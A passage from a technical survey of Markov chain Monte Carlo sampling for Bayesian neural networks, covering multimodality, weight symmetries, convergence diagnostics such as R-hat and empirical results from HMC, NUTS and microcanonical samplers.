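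A log-Sobolev inequality is a weaker condition than strong log-concavity and allows the target to have several peaks. Its constant $\alpha$ sets the rate at which continuous Langevin dynamics approaches the target. Known samplers need a number of gradient evaluations roughly proportional to $\Lambda/\alpha$, and Zhou and Suzuki prove that no sampler can improve on this in the worst case. But a high barrier between peaks can make $\alpha$ exponentially small, so a bound that is linear in $\Lambda/\alpha$ can still be extremely large.

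He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, make no assumption about convexity at all. They require only that the gradient of $U$ changes at a limited rate $\Lambda$ and that the mean squared distance of samples from the origin is at most $M$. In the worst case, an algorithm that can evaluate $U$ and its gradient needs

$$\left(\frac{\Lambda M}{d\,\epsilon}\right)^{\Theta(d)}$$

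evaluations, where $\Theta(d)$ stands for an exponent proportional to $d$. They prove that some distributions require this many and that one algorithm achieves it. The exponent in their lower bound is close to $d/2$. Take $d = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\Lambda M = d$, which is the value for a standard Gaussian. Apart from a constant inside the bracket, the bound is then $100^{50} = 10^{100}$. Baglioni and colleagues likewise put the point at which guarantees become uninformative at about 100 dimensions.

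He and Zhang's hard cases put a small lump of probability in one of exponentially many places, so the sampler has to search nearly all of them. Network posteriors may be very different, and the theorem does not establish whether they are hard to sample. But a guarantee of reliable sampling would have to use some special property of networks, as the positive results for very wide networks do. Deep networks do not even satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition, because their output multiplies the weights of successive layers, so the curvature can grow without limit as the weights grow.

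### How a single peak can trap a chain

Multiple peaks are not the only danger. Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, describe posteriors with one peak that local samplers can take exponentially long to find. Their simplest illustration has a parameter $\theta$ on a sphere in $n$ dimensions, with a uniform prior. Let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and the true parameter. The log-likelihood is $n s u^3/2$, where $s$ is the strength of the signal, so it rises steadily as the chain approaches the truth. Nearly all of the sphere's volume, however, lies close to $u = 0$. The posterior mass near a given $u$ is roughly $e^{nF(u)}$, with

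$$F(u) = \frac{s\,u^3}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(1-u^2).$$

The first term is the gain in fit and the second is the loss of volume. At $s = 2.1$, $F$ is 0 at $u = 0$, falls to −0.020 near $u = 0.37$ and rises to 0.030 near $u = 0.76$. In 1,000 dimensions the region around 0.76 therefore has about $10^{13}$ times the mass of the region around 0. To move from the region around 0 to the one around 0.76, a chain with small steps must cross a band with only about a billionth of the mass of the region around 0. A chain started from a random draw from the prior almost always begins on the $u = 0$ side of this band.

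Bandeira and colleagues prove that similar barriers can occur in nonlinear regression with Gaussian process priors and can trap pCN and MALA for an exponentially long time. A chain stuck behind such a barrier looks equilibrated. The proofs concern unfavourable starting points and samplers with small steps, and do not cover neural networks. A good starting point can avoid the problem, but someone sampling a deep network's posterior from random initial weights may be unable to tell whether their starting point is good.

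### Counting the symmetric copies

Network posteriors have many peaks, most of them exact copies of one another. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A hidden layer of $N$ units therefore has $N!$ equivalent orderings.

If the activation function is odd, meaning that $\sigma(-h) = -\sigma(h)$, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the network's output unchanged, because the unit's activation and the weights that multiply it in the next layer both change sign. Tanh and Erf are both odd. Each of a layer's $N$ units can be flipped or left alone, which gives $2^N$ combinations. Combined with the $N!$ orderings of the units, this makes $N!\cdot 2^N$ equivalent versions of the layer. A layer of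 three tanh units has $6 \times 8 = 48$. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the number for 128 tanh units as $1.31\times 10^{254}$. The counts for different layers multiply, so a network with five layers of 200 Erf units has about $10^{2175}$ copies of almost every set of weights.

All symmetric copies of a network have the same likelihood and, under a Gaussian prior with equal variances, the same prior density. If the posterior were log-concave, the average of these equally probable copies would be at least as probable as the copies themselves. With an odd activation function, the sign-flipped copies of any network average to zero in every weight. The all-zero network, which outputs zero for every input, would therefore need at least as high a posterior density as any other network. The posterior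 is thus not log-concave if some network fits the data better than the all-zero network by enough to make up for its lower prior density.

ReLU has no sign flips, but multiplying its input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing what the network computes. The copies now form a continuous curve, and Wiese and colleagues leave ReLU out of their results because the number of copies is infinite. The likelihood is constant along the curve, so with a flat prior nothing would stop a chain from drifting along it indefinitely. The Gaussian prior does stop it, because it penalises the sum of squared weights. For a unit with $N$ incoming and $N$ outgoing weights of typical size, the density relative to $c = 1$ is

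$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{N}{2}\left(c-\frac{1}{c}\right)^2\right].$$

With $N = 200$ this is 2.6 percent at $c = 1.1$ and about $10^{-30}$ at $c = 1.5$.

Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, blame symmetric modes for low acceptance rates, trapped chains and wasted computing time. However, a chain trapped in one symmetric copy of the posterior still gives the right averages of outputs if it samples that copy thoroughly, because quantities such as the test error have the same average over every copy. It can still get the averages of individual weights wrong. With an odd activation function, the exact posterior mean of every weight is zero, and a chain that stays in one copy will usually give some other value.

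### Modes that compute different functions

The more serious worry is that a chain may miss regions whose networks fit the training data but make different predictions on other inputs. Suppose one region holds 90 percent of the posterior probability and has an average test error of 0.1, while a second holds the remaining 10 percent and has an average test error of 0.3. The correct average is 0.12, but a chain confined to the second region would give 0.3.

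Wiese and colleagues suggest running many independent chains instead of one long one. In a shorter version of their paper, they assume three functionally distinct modes, which a new chain finds with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and derive an upper bound of 1,274 chains for finding all three. The bound is conservative, since 56 chains would miss the rarest mode less than 1 percent of the time. They tested the method on networks with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units, taking one sample from each chain. In all but one experiment, these samples predicted held-out data at least as well as an ensemble of ten trained networks or 1,274 samples from a single chain.

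The calculation assumes a number of modes. Wiese and colleagues think a small number is reasonable because approximations that explore only a few regions predict well. This evidence is indirect, and there could be a mode that none of these methods reaches.

Even if the chains found every mode, pooling them would raise the same weighting problem as Paulin and colleagues' local sampling, because the share of chains that end up in a region can be very different from its posterior probability. If 57 percent of the chains end up in a region with 5 percent of the posterior, that region gets more than eleven times its proper weight. Correcting the weights would require either chains that move between regions or a separate estimate of each region's probability.

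### Layers that move at different speeds

Even within one region, some weights can take far longer to equilibrate than others. The gradient for an early layer depends on how a change there passes through all the later layers. Suppose the activations have a similar size in every layer, but the gradient halves each time it passes back through a layer. In a network with ten hidden layers, the first layer's gradient is $2^9 = 512$ times smaller than the tenth's. Near a good fit, the curvature of the loss scales with the square of the output's gradient, so the curvature is about 260,000 times smaller for the first layer's weights than for the tenth's.

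If the curvature in the tenth layer is 100, LMC with a step size of 0.001 needs about 10 steps to decorrelate from its starting position there. In the first layer, where the data add only 0.0004 to the prior's curvature of 0.005, this takes about 190,000 steps. Larger steps would speed up sampling in the first layer, but steps above 0.02 would make it unstable in the tenth.

The prior keeps this slowdown from getting any worse. ReLU networks without biases have a further safeguard. Doubling all the weights of one layer doubles the output, from which it follows that

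$$\sum_{ij} W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial W^{(\ell)}_{ij}} = f$$

for every layer $\ell$. The gradient of a nonzero output therefore cannot vanish in one layer while it survives in the others.

*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) presents a sampler that takes shorter steps where the landscape is steep and longer steps where it is flat. It adjusts the steps by rescaling time, which avoids the bias of some earlier adaptive samplers. Because rescaling time speeds up or slows down all the weights together, it helps a chain that moves from a steep region to a flat one, but helps much less when the landscape at a single point is steep along one layer's weights and flat along another's.

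Near one solution, the slow weights in the ten-layer example may have little effect on the test error, like unconstrained directions. But reaching a different solution could require a large, coordinated change in those weights.

Different speeds were already a difficulty when Radford Neal used HMC for small networks in the 1990s. His models also sampled hyperparameters that control the variance of groups of weights, usually by alternating between HMC for the weights and a separate update for the hyperparameters. Long HMC trajectories reduce the random walk of the weights but leave fewer updates for the hyperparameters. Neal returned to the problem in *Non-reversibly updating a uniform [0,1] value for Metropolis accept/reject decisions* (2020), with a Langevin method that updates the hyperparameters more often. For a network with 12 tanh units, trained on 300 cases, this method reduced the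 hyperparameters' average autocorrelation time by a factor of only 1.25 compared with the best-tuned HMC. Baglioni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the prior variances.

Papamarkou and colleagues found it challenging to reach convergence in a fixed sampling time even with fewer than a hundred parameters, although their unconverged chains predicted well. This suggests that the number of dimensions is not the only cause of poor convergence. The result is weak evidence about large networks, which have many spare weights and may offer chains ways around obstacles that would block them in a small network.

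### Poor local minima and connected solutions

Baglioni and colleagues link the old scepticism to a belief that the loss landscapes of deep networks are full of bad local minima. On that view, training succeeds only because the optimization algorithm is biased away from these minima. A sampler cannot rely on such a bias because it must follow the posterior, so one would expect it to get stuck.

Later work revised this view for overparametrized networks, which have many more weights than they need to fit the training data. Their loss landscapes seem to have broad, fairly flat basins that connect to the global minima. In 2018, two groups, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al., trained networks from different random starts and found curved paths of low loss between the solutions, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab constructed such paths between image classifiers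 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), and found that the loss along a path was often lower than at its ends.

This is good evidence against the idea that separately trained solutions must sit in isolated minima. It is less informative about sampling, because an optimizer succeeds if it reaches any good solution, whereas a sampler has to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, which depends on the region's volume as well as its loss. Sampling can even be easy when optimization is hard. Ma and colleagues construct landscapes in which finding the lowest point takes a number of steps exponential in the dimension, while Langevin sampling needs only a polynomial number. The lowest point lies in a tiny region with so little probability that the sampler can be accurate without finding it.

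A narrow passage between regions can hinder sampling even when the loss along it is constant. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate this with a valley $V(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}g(y)\,x^2$, where $y$ is the position along the valley floor and $x$ is the distance from it. The floor is level, but the walls are steeper where $g$ is larger. Integrating $e^{-V/T}$ over $x$ gives a density for $y$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$, so a particle spends less time in the narrow parts. (The effective potential printed in the paper, $T\ln g$, is twice as large as this integral implies.) The effect multiplies with the number of directions across the valley. If the curvature is 10 percent higher in each of 1,000 directions, the density falls by a factor of $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times 10^{20}$, even though the loss along the floor is constant. Raising the temperature does not widen such a bottleneck relative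 to its ends.

In the image classifiers, curvature rose from both ends of each path towards the middle. Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and trained them with stochastic gradient descent, projecting every update back onto the path. The networks drifted towards the nearest end, even where this increased the loss, and did so faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate.

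That experiment used minibatch noise, which does not sample the posterior. The algorithm that found the paths searches for low loss, so it may have missed wider ones. How often a chain crosses between two regions depends on the total posterior mass of all the paths between them, and the curvature along one path is only a rough guide to that total.

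## The case that averages over network outputs can be sampled reliably

A chain that never leaves one region of weight space can still give the right test error if the networks in that region behave like those in the rest of the posterior. Optimists about sampling deep networks accept that no feasible run will visit more than a tiny fraction of the regions, but they argue that estimating averages over network outputs does not require visiting more.

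### Why outputs are an easier target

The data enter the posterior only through the loss, and the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the $P$ training inputs. Call these outputs $f_1,\dots,f_P$, and let $f_0$ be the output on a test input. If $\rho(f_0,f_1,\dots,f_P)$ is their joint distribution when the weights follow the prior, their posterior distribution is

$$p(f_0,f_1,\dots,f_P \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \rho(f_0,f_1,\dots,f_P)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}(y_\mu-f_\mu)^2\Big).$$

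This distribution no longer involves the weights. With 500 training examples, it covers 501 numbers, while the earlier example network, with five hidden layers of width 200, has more than 160,000 weights. Baglioni and colleagues think this reduction partly explains why their chains gave consistent results.

The formula is not a shortcut for computation, because $\rho$ has no tractable exact form for a finite, deep, nonlinear network. The sampler still has to move through weight space. But the formula does show what the sampler has to get right. Suppose that a chain thoroughly samples a region $A$ that holds a fraction $w$ of the posterior probability, and never leaves it. The error in its average of an observable $B$ is

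$$\langle B\rangle_A-\langle B\rangle = (1-w)\,\big(\langle B\rangle_A-\langle B\rangle_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

If the average test error is 0.100 in the region a chain explores and 0.101 over the rest of the posterior, the chain's estimate is off by at most 0.001, even if the chain misses nearly all of the posterior. The case for sampling deep networks depends on this difference between regions being small. It is zero between exact symmetric copies of a region, and otherwise varies with the network, the data and the quantity being averaged.

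The smallest example has two weights. A single tanh unit computes $f(x)=a\tanh(wx)$, and because tanh is odd, $(a,w)=(-1,-1)$ gives the same function as $(1,1)$. Suppose that the data favour outputs close to $\tanh(x)$ and that two chains settle near these two points:

| Average of | Chain near (1, 1) | Chain near (−1, −1) | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $w$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
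| Output at $x=1$ | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two chains give completely different estimates of the weights, both wrong, but the same correct estimate of the output. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a chain, R-hat, which compares the variation between and within chains, is about 14 for either weight and close to 1 for the output. A chain moving from one point to the other in small steps would have to pass through $a=0$, where the network outputs zero for every input and fits the data badly, but estimating the average output doesn't require this crossing. Pooling the samples and averaging the weights before computing an output would give the useless network $a=w=0$.

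Other settings are only approximately equivalent. When $wx$ is small, tanh is nearly linear and the output depends mainly on the product $aw$. For inputs between −1 and 1, the outputs for $(2,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,0.2)$ differ by at most 1 percent. A chain that drifts slowly between these settings has a long autocorrelation time for $a$ and $w$, but the drift hardly changes the output.

### How many directions a chain has to explore

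The same thing happens on a larger scale wherever a network is roughly linear in its weights. Near some set of weights $\theta^*$, write

$$f_\mu(\theta)\approx f_\mu(\theta^*)+g_\mu\cdot(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $g_\mu$ is the gradient of output $\mu$ with respect to the weights. The gradients of the $P$ training outputs and one test output span at most $P+1$ directions. Moving the weights in any other direction changes none of these outputs, and the posterior there is the same as the prior.

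LMC adds equal noise in every direction, and the Gaussian prior is also the same in every direction, so motion within the $P+1$ relevant directions is independent of motion in the others. In this approximation, the outputs behave like a chain in $P+1 = 501$ dimensions, whether the network has 160,000 weights or 160 million.

The test outputs can take much longer to settle than the training error, because part of a test output's gradient is usually perpendicular to all the training gradients. The training data have no influence in that direction, so the chain relaxes as slowly there as in the unconstrained directions of the earlier LMC example, over about 200,000 steps at $T=0.01$.

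The approximation also fails over longer distances because the gradients change as the weights move, so a direction that is irrelevant at one point of the chain may matter at another. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether output averages are reliable in real networks.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

Izmailov and colleagues ran the first large test in 2021. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They also sampled the weights of a network that combined convolutional layers with a long short-term memory, which reads text in order, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

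They changed the usual training set-up so that the posterior was well defined. Batch normalization makes a network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, because it makes the meaning of the likelihood unclear. All the main runs used the ordinary Bayesian posterior, without tempering.

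| | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance of each weight | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Leapfrog steps per iteration | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Number of chains | 3 | 3 |
| Burn-in iterations per chain | 50 | 50 |
| Samples kept per chain | 240 | 400 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |

The trajectory-length rule and a step size of 0.00001 determine the number of leapfrog steps, which reached 100,000 per iteration in some experiments. At an hour per sample, even three CIFAR-10 chains running in parallel on the 512 chips would need about 12 days. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for training one network in the usual way.

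Izmailov and colleagues checked the assumption behind this rule by estimating the standard deviation of every weight from the samples. For most weights, it was close to the prior's. We would expect this if the data restrict certain combinations of weights but leave most individual weights almost as free to vary as under the prior.

To choose the burn-in, they discarded a varying number of initial iterations and scored the predictions of the next 100 samples from each chain. On IMDB the scores showed no visible trend, so 10 iterations would have been enough. On CIFAR-10 the scores rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations, so they used that burn-in for both datasets.

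### Agreement between the chains

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every class probability on the test set. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB. It was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in weight space. These networks of practical size show the same pattern as the two-weight example.

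With three chains of 240 samples and the paper's version of R-hat, a value below 1.1 means that the standard deviation of the three chain averages is less than about 28 percent of the standard deviation within a chain. Chains that all sample the same distribution can exceed this limit by chance if successive samples are strongly correlated. With about 31 effective samples per chain, chance alone would give roughly 9 percent of the probabilities an R-hat above 1.1. The remaining 9 percent on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from too few independent samples, real differences between the regions, or both.

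A second test compared one long chain with two or three shorter ones that used the same total computation. If each chain were trapped among networks with similar predictions, several chains trapped in different places would give more varied predictions than one long chain, and probably a better average. Two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that energy barriers do little to obstruct HMC in these posteriors.

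Individual samples from a single chain also differed considerably, so the chain was not just fluctuating around one trained network. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the predicted probability of the correct class moved between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along the chain.

Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from the same chain, taken at iterations 1, 51 and 101 after burn-in. The samples lay on three peaks that looked isolated. But HMC is very unlikely to jump between truly isolated modes, so a route outside the plane must have connected them. For CIFAR-10, the density on a plane through samples from three different chains looked more regular and symmetric, another sign that the chains had not mixed in weight space.

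They interpret this as a stronger form of mode connectivity. A sampler, rather than an optimizer, appears to have followed paths between solutions and found functionally different networks along them. This helps answer the worry about narrow passages, but it does not show how much of the posterior these connected regions contain.

A smaller experiment made the comparison easier to see. Its 120 training points lay in three separate intervals on a line, and their targets came from a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and weights drawn from the prior. Two HMC chains sampled the posterior of the same architecture. Each ran for 100 iterations of 15,708 leapfrog steps, and the last 70 samples from each were kept. The mean and standard deviation of the predictions were almost identical in the two chains, even in the gaps between the intervals, where the data provide little information.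 However, both chains started from independent random weights about 20 times smaller than the prior typically gives. Both starting points were therefore close to zero, so the experiment did not test whether distant starting points lead to the same predictions.

### Averages over a test set and predictions for single images

Agreement on the accuracy over a whole test set does not imply agreement on every image. Izmailov and colleagues compared the predictions of one CIFAR-10 chain with the pooled predictions of the other two. They did this for ordinary test images and for versions with added noise, blur and other corruptions:

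| Test images | Accuracy of one chain | Same predicted class as the other two | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 ± 0.3% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Corrupted | 70.9 ± 0.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |

Accuracy on ordinary images varied by only a quarter of a percentage point between chains, yet the predicted class changed for 6 percent of the images. Accuracy can stay similar because images that one chain gets right and the others get wrong can offset images where the reverse happens. The chains disagreed more than twice as often on corrupted images, which are unlike the training data.

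Some of this disagreement must be statistical error, since one chain supplies only 240 correlated samples, and longer runs would reduce that error. Still, the disagreement limits how precisely one can judge other methods against these chains. The study's best minibatch sampler predicted the same class as HMC for 92.7 percent of the ordinary images, only slightly below the 94.0 percent for another HMC chain. The total variation distance separates them better, at 0.099 for the minibatch sampler and 0.074 for the other HMC chain.

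Izmailov and colleagues say they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions. This fairly describes the accuracy and most of the probabilities, but slightly overstates the case for the CIFAR-10 images on which the chains disagree. They also acknowledge that the chains might all have missed a region containing most of the posterior probability, in which case even perfect agreement between them would be misleading.

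Their main runs also used a temperature at which sampling is relatively easy. When they raised the whole IMDB posterior to the power $1/T$ with $T=0.03$, they had to reduce the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0000003 to keep the acceptance rate close to 100 percent. Sampling at low temperatures also needed double-precision arithmetic, which their specialised chips did not support.

### Deep networks at low temperature

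Baglioni and colleagues used much smaller datasets but covered many more depths and loads. Their three tasks were telling the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and learning labels that a linear rule assigned to random Gaussian inputs. They sampled Erf and ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 500 training examples and up to about ten hidden layers, mostly at a temperature of 0.1. They ran LMC and often repeated the measurement independently with NUTS.

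Baglioni and colleagues report consistent results from independent chains at network sizes of about a million, counted as $L\times N^2$. That figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the networks with ten hidden layers of width 200 come to 400,000 by the same count. These networks have 360,000 weights between the hidden layers and another 60,000 in the first layer, which takes 300-dimensional Gaussian inputs.

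The most detailed evidence comes from two LMC chains for a ReLU network with five hidden layers, trained on 500 photographs of cars and planes at $T=0.01$. The chains had independent starting weights and noise. Baglioni and colleagues compared the mean and standard deviation of the output on individual test images, and the chains agreed on the images shown in the paper. R-hat, averaged over the 1,000 test images, was close to 1. Comparing outputs image by image is stricter than comparing test errors, because differences on separate images cannot cancel. This is a single example, though Baglioni and colleagues present it as representative of their well-behaved runs.

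In the same run, the estimated uncertainty in the average test error levelled off once the blocks were longer than about 500,000 LMC steps. This is the same order of magnitude as the relaxation time of 200,000 steps that the linear approximation gives for the slowest part of a test output at these settings. A chain of 10 million steps contains about 20 such blocks, which is enough for a useful average, but a much slower sampler or a much shorter run could leave too few.

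As another check, Baglioni and colleagues measured how far the sampled training and test errors lay from the infinite-width formulas, and how much of this gap their own approximate theory explained. Measured by squared relative error and averaged over the three datasets, the theory explained 99 percent of the gap for the training error and 95 percent for the test error with Erf, and 98 and 97 percent with ReLU. Agreement this close across so many depths, loads and datasets would be surprising if the chains were stuck in unrepresentative regions.

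They found similar agreement for convolutional networks, this time on individual images. For 400 test images, they compared the predicted and sampled changes in the output's mean and variance relative to the infinite-width limit. The theory reproduced much of the variation between images in a three-layer and a four-layer regression network. In a ten-class classifier, it overestimated many of the changes in the mean.

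However, in some ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers, the averages on the temporary plateau also matched the approximate theory, and they changed when the chain left the plateau. Agreement with the theory can therefore support the view that a chain has sampled some stable state well, but it does not establish that this state dominates the posterior.

### When the weights themselves matter

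Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, want more than predictions. They look for networks in which most connections can be removed without much loss of accuracy. Their prior tends to divide each hidden unit's total variance unevenly among its incoming weights, so that many of them end up close to zero. They sampled networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, using four NUTS chains with 1,000 warm-up iterations and 1,000 samples each. Even at this size, they describe convergence as a well-known difficulty, because the posterior has several modes and the data cannot identify every parameter.

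They removed connections in two ways. The first prunes each sampled network according to its own weights and then averages the predictions. The second averages the absolute value of each weight over all the samples and removes the connections with the lowest averages from every network.

Only the first method is reliable when hidden units can swap places. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, where one unit has a weight of 2 from the first input and 0 from the second, and the other unit has the reverse. The posterior gives equal probability to both orderings of the units, so every connection has an average absolute weight of 1 in the exact posterior. The second method then gives no basis for choosing which connections to remove, although half of them have zero weight in every sampled network. It does identify these connections if the chain stays in one ordering. The first method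 gives the same predictions whether the chain stays in one ordering or mixes perfectly.

The same symmetry holds for the 16 units in Arnstad and colleagues' networks, because their prior treats all hidden units alike. In the exact posterior, the average absolute weight from a given input is the same for every unit, so a shared set of removed connections could only drop whole inputs. Any finer pattern in the averages reflects the orderings that the chains happened to visit. When predicting the age of abalones, networks with one version of the prior kept their accuracy over a wide range of pruning, even with the shared method. This supports using the method in practice, but it does not mean that the chains' averages for individual connections matched those of the posterior.

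Some summaries of the weights do not have this problem. Arnstad and colleagues also estimate the effective number of parameters, a measure of how many directions in weight space the data determine. For each sampled network they use a linear approximation and compute

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\sum_j\frac{\omega_j}{1+\omega_j},$$

where $\omega_j$ compares the strength of the data with the strength of the prior along direction $j$. A direction that the data determine well contributes almost 1, and one that they barely affect contributes almost 0. Reordering the hidden units rearranges the weights but leaves the sum unchanged. A chain that thoroughly samples one ordering can therefore estimate the average of $m_{\text{eff}}$ as well as one that visits them all. With 100 training examples and independent inputs, the values were much higher under a Gaussian prior than under the priors that favour sparse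 networks.

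## The case that good predictions do not need a converged chain

Anyone who needs only predictions can test them on held-out data, whether or not the chain that produced them has converged. Many practitioners therefore defend sampling without requiring that chains agree. They accept that perhaps no feasible run samples the full posterior, but argue that an average over sampled networks can still predict better than a single trained network and give better-calibrated probabilities.

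### Small networks whose chains did not converge

Papamarkou and colleagues made this case with networks of only 9 to 29 weights and biases, using sigmoid units and a Gaussian prior of variance 10. One of their four classification tasks was a noisy version of exclusive-or (XOR), where the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs exceeds 0.5. The other three were to predict diabetes from medical measurements, and penguin species and hawk species from body measurements.

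For each task they ran ten random-walk Metropolis–Hastings chains and ten HMC chains, keeping 100,000 iterations per chain after burn-in. On XOR they also tried ten random-walk chains that swap states with one another. R-hat and the effective sample size in the table are multivariate versions, each summarising all the weights in one number.

| Task | Sampler | R-hat | Effective sample size per chain | Test accuracy |
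|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Random walk | 1.21 | 540 | 75.9% |
| XOR | HMC | 13.87 | 25,448 | 74.8% |
| XOR | Swapping chains | 2.29 | 4,083 | 87.6% |
| Diabetes | Random walk | 1.0007 | 93 | 79.3% |
| Diabetes | HMC | 1.0001 | 718 | 80.4% |
| Penguins | Random walk | 1.02 | 217 | 100% |
| Penguins | HMC | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% |
| Hawks | Random walk | 1.03 | 168 | 98.0% |
| Hawks | HMC | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98.0% |

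Only the diabetes chains met the usual strict R-hat limit of 1.01, and their effective sample sizes were the lowest for each sampler. Yet the penguin and hawk predictions were nearly perfect and varied little between chains. The predicted probabilities were also informative. One random-walk chain assigned a probability of 0.996 to the correct species for a typical red-tailed hawk, but only 0.527 for one whose measurements resembled a Cooper's hawk's.

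Symmetry explains part of the contrast between weights and predictions. For example, the same output weight settled near 8 in one of the XOR chains and near −8 in another.

But symmetry cannot explain the poor XOR accuracy. Maps of the predictions from two HMC chains show that each chain fit about half of the input square and gave very uncertain predictions for the rest. Correct predictions on one half and chance accuracy on the other give an overall accuracy of 75 percent, almost exactly the HMC average. The large effective sample size means only that each chain sampled its own region of the posterior efficiently. The network can do better, since gradient descent from random starts produced many solutions with test accuracy above 85 percent.

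The swapping chains did better, probably because each chain's average combined samples from several regions. The swaps allowed this because all ten chains had the same target distribution. The XOR result therefore supports averaging over regions, but it is also a case where an unconverged chain gives clearly worse predictions.

### Chains started from trained networks

In larger networks, a chain that starts from random weights may never reach weights that predict well. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) sampled networks with up to seven layers on six standard regression datasets and counted the chains that predicted better than linear regression. With three hidden layers of 32 tanh units, only 31 percent of the NUTS chains did so on one dataset and 39 percent on another, and with ReLU units none did. Many of the failed chains got stuck almost immediately, and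 a much longer warm-up rarely helped.

They had better results when they chose the starting points by training. The method has three steps:

1. Train several networks separately from different random weights, which gives an ordinary deep ensemble.
2. Start one NUTS chain from each trained network, with the usual prior and a warm-up of only 100 steps.
3. Pool the samples from all the chains and average their predictions.

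On networks with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, this removed the stuck chains. The table lists test log-likelihoods, which can be positive because regression models predict densities rather than probabilities.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | Sampling, 10 samples | Sampling, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Bike sharing | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Concrete | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
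| Energy | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.08 |

On four of the six datasets, ten samples gave most of the improvement over the deep ensemble. Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 added very little. In a separate test on the airfoil data, prediction intervals from few chains were too narrow, and adding chains brought their coverage close to the nominal level.

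Sommer and colleagues recommend running several chains, taking several samples from each, and checking each chain separately. Their main check is to cut a chain into four pieces and compute R-hat between them for each layer. They also plot the test log-likelihood as a chain's samples accumulate to see whether it levels off.

They advise against requiring different chains to agree, even in their predictions. They think the chains should visit different modes, and they found substantial differences between the chains of a well-calibrated model. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, treated agreement in predictions as evidence of good mixing. If disagreement is expected, users can no longer treat it as a sign that the chains may represent the posterior in the wrong proportions.

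A few chains may be enough for good predictions. In a seven-layer network, the first layer's weights stayed in separate modes, while weights in the middle layers moved much more freely. One conjecture is that the chains need to cover only the few distinct modes of the early layers.

### What the sampling costs

NUTS made the sampling phase much slower than the training phase. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* replaces NUTS with a sampler that always takes 60,000 steps per chain, with two gradient evaluations per step, for a total of 120,000. In the paper's tests, NUTS usually ran close to its limit of 1,024 gradient evaluations per sample, or about 1.1 million per chain, so the new method needs roughly a ninth as many.

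On the protein dataset, training the ensemble took 12 minutes. Sampling took another 20 minutes with the microcanonical method, which reached a test log-likelihood of −0.750, or 153 minutes with NUTS, which reached −0.760. The ensemble alone reached −1.024. Sampling helped less in some larger networks. It raised the accuracy of a convolutional network that recognises clothing, with about 62,000 weights, from 91.8 percent for the deep ensemble to 92.5 percent. It gave no improvement on one film-review classifier with 68,000 weights. *bde* (2026), a Python package, implements the method with an interface compatible with scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

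These runs still used the full dataset for each gradient. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* introduces a version that uses minibatches and tests it on image classifiers with millions of weights:

| Network and data | Method | Test log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% |
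| | Microcanonical, minibatch | −0.260 | 91.4% |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights, Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.4% |
| | Microcanonical, minibatch | −0.771 | 77.3% |

Cyclical SGLD repeatedly raises and lowers its step size so that a chain can move between regions. Both samplers achieved clearly better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble, though accuracy differed only slightly.

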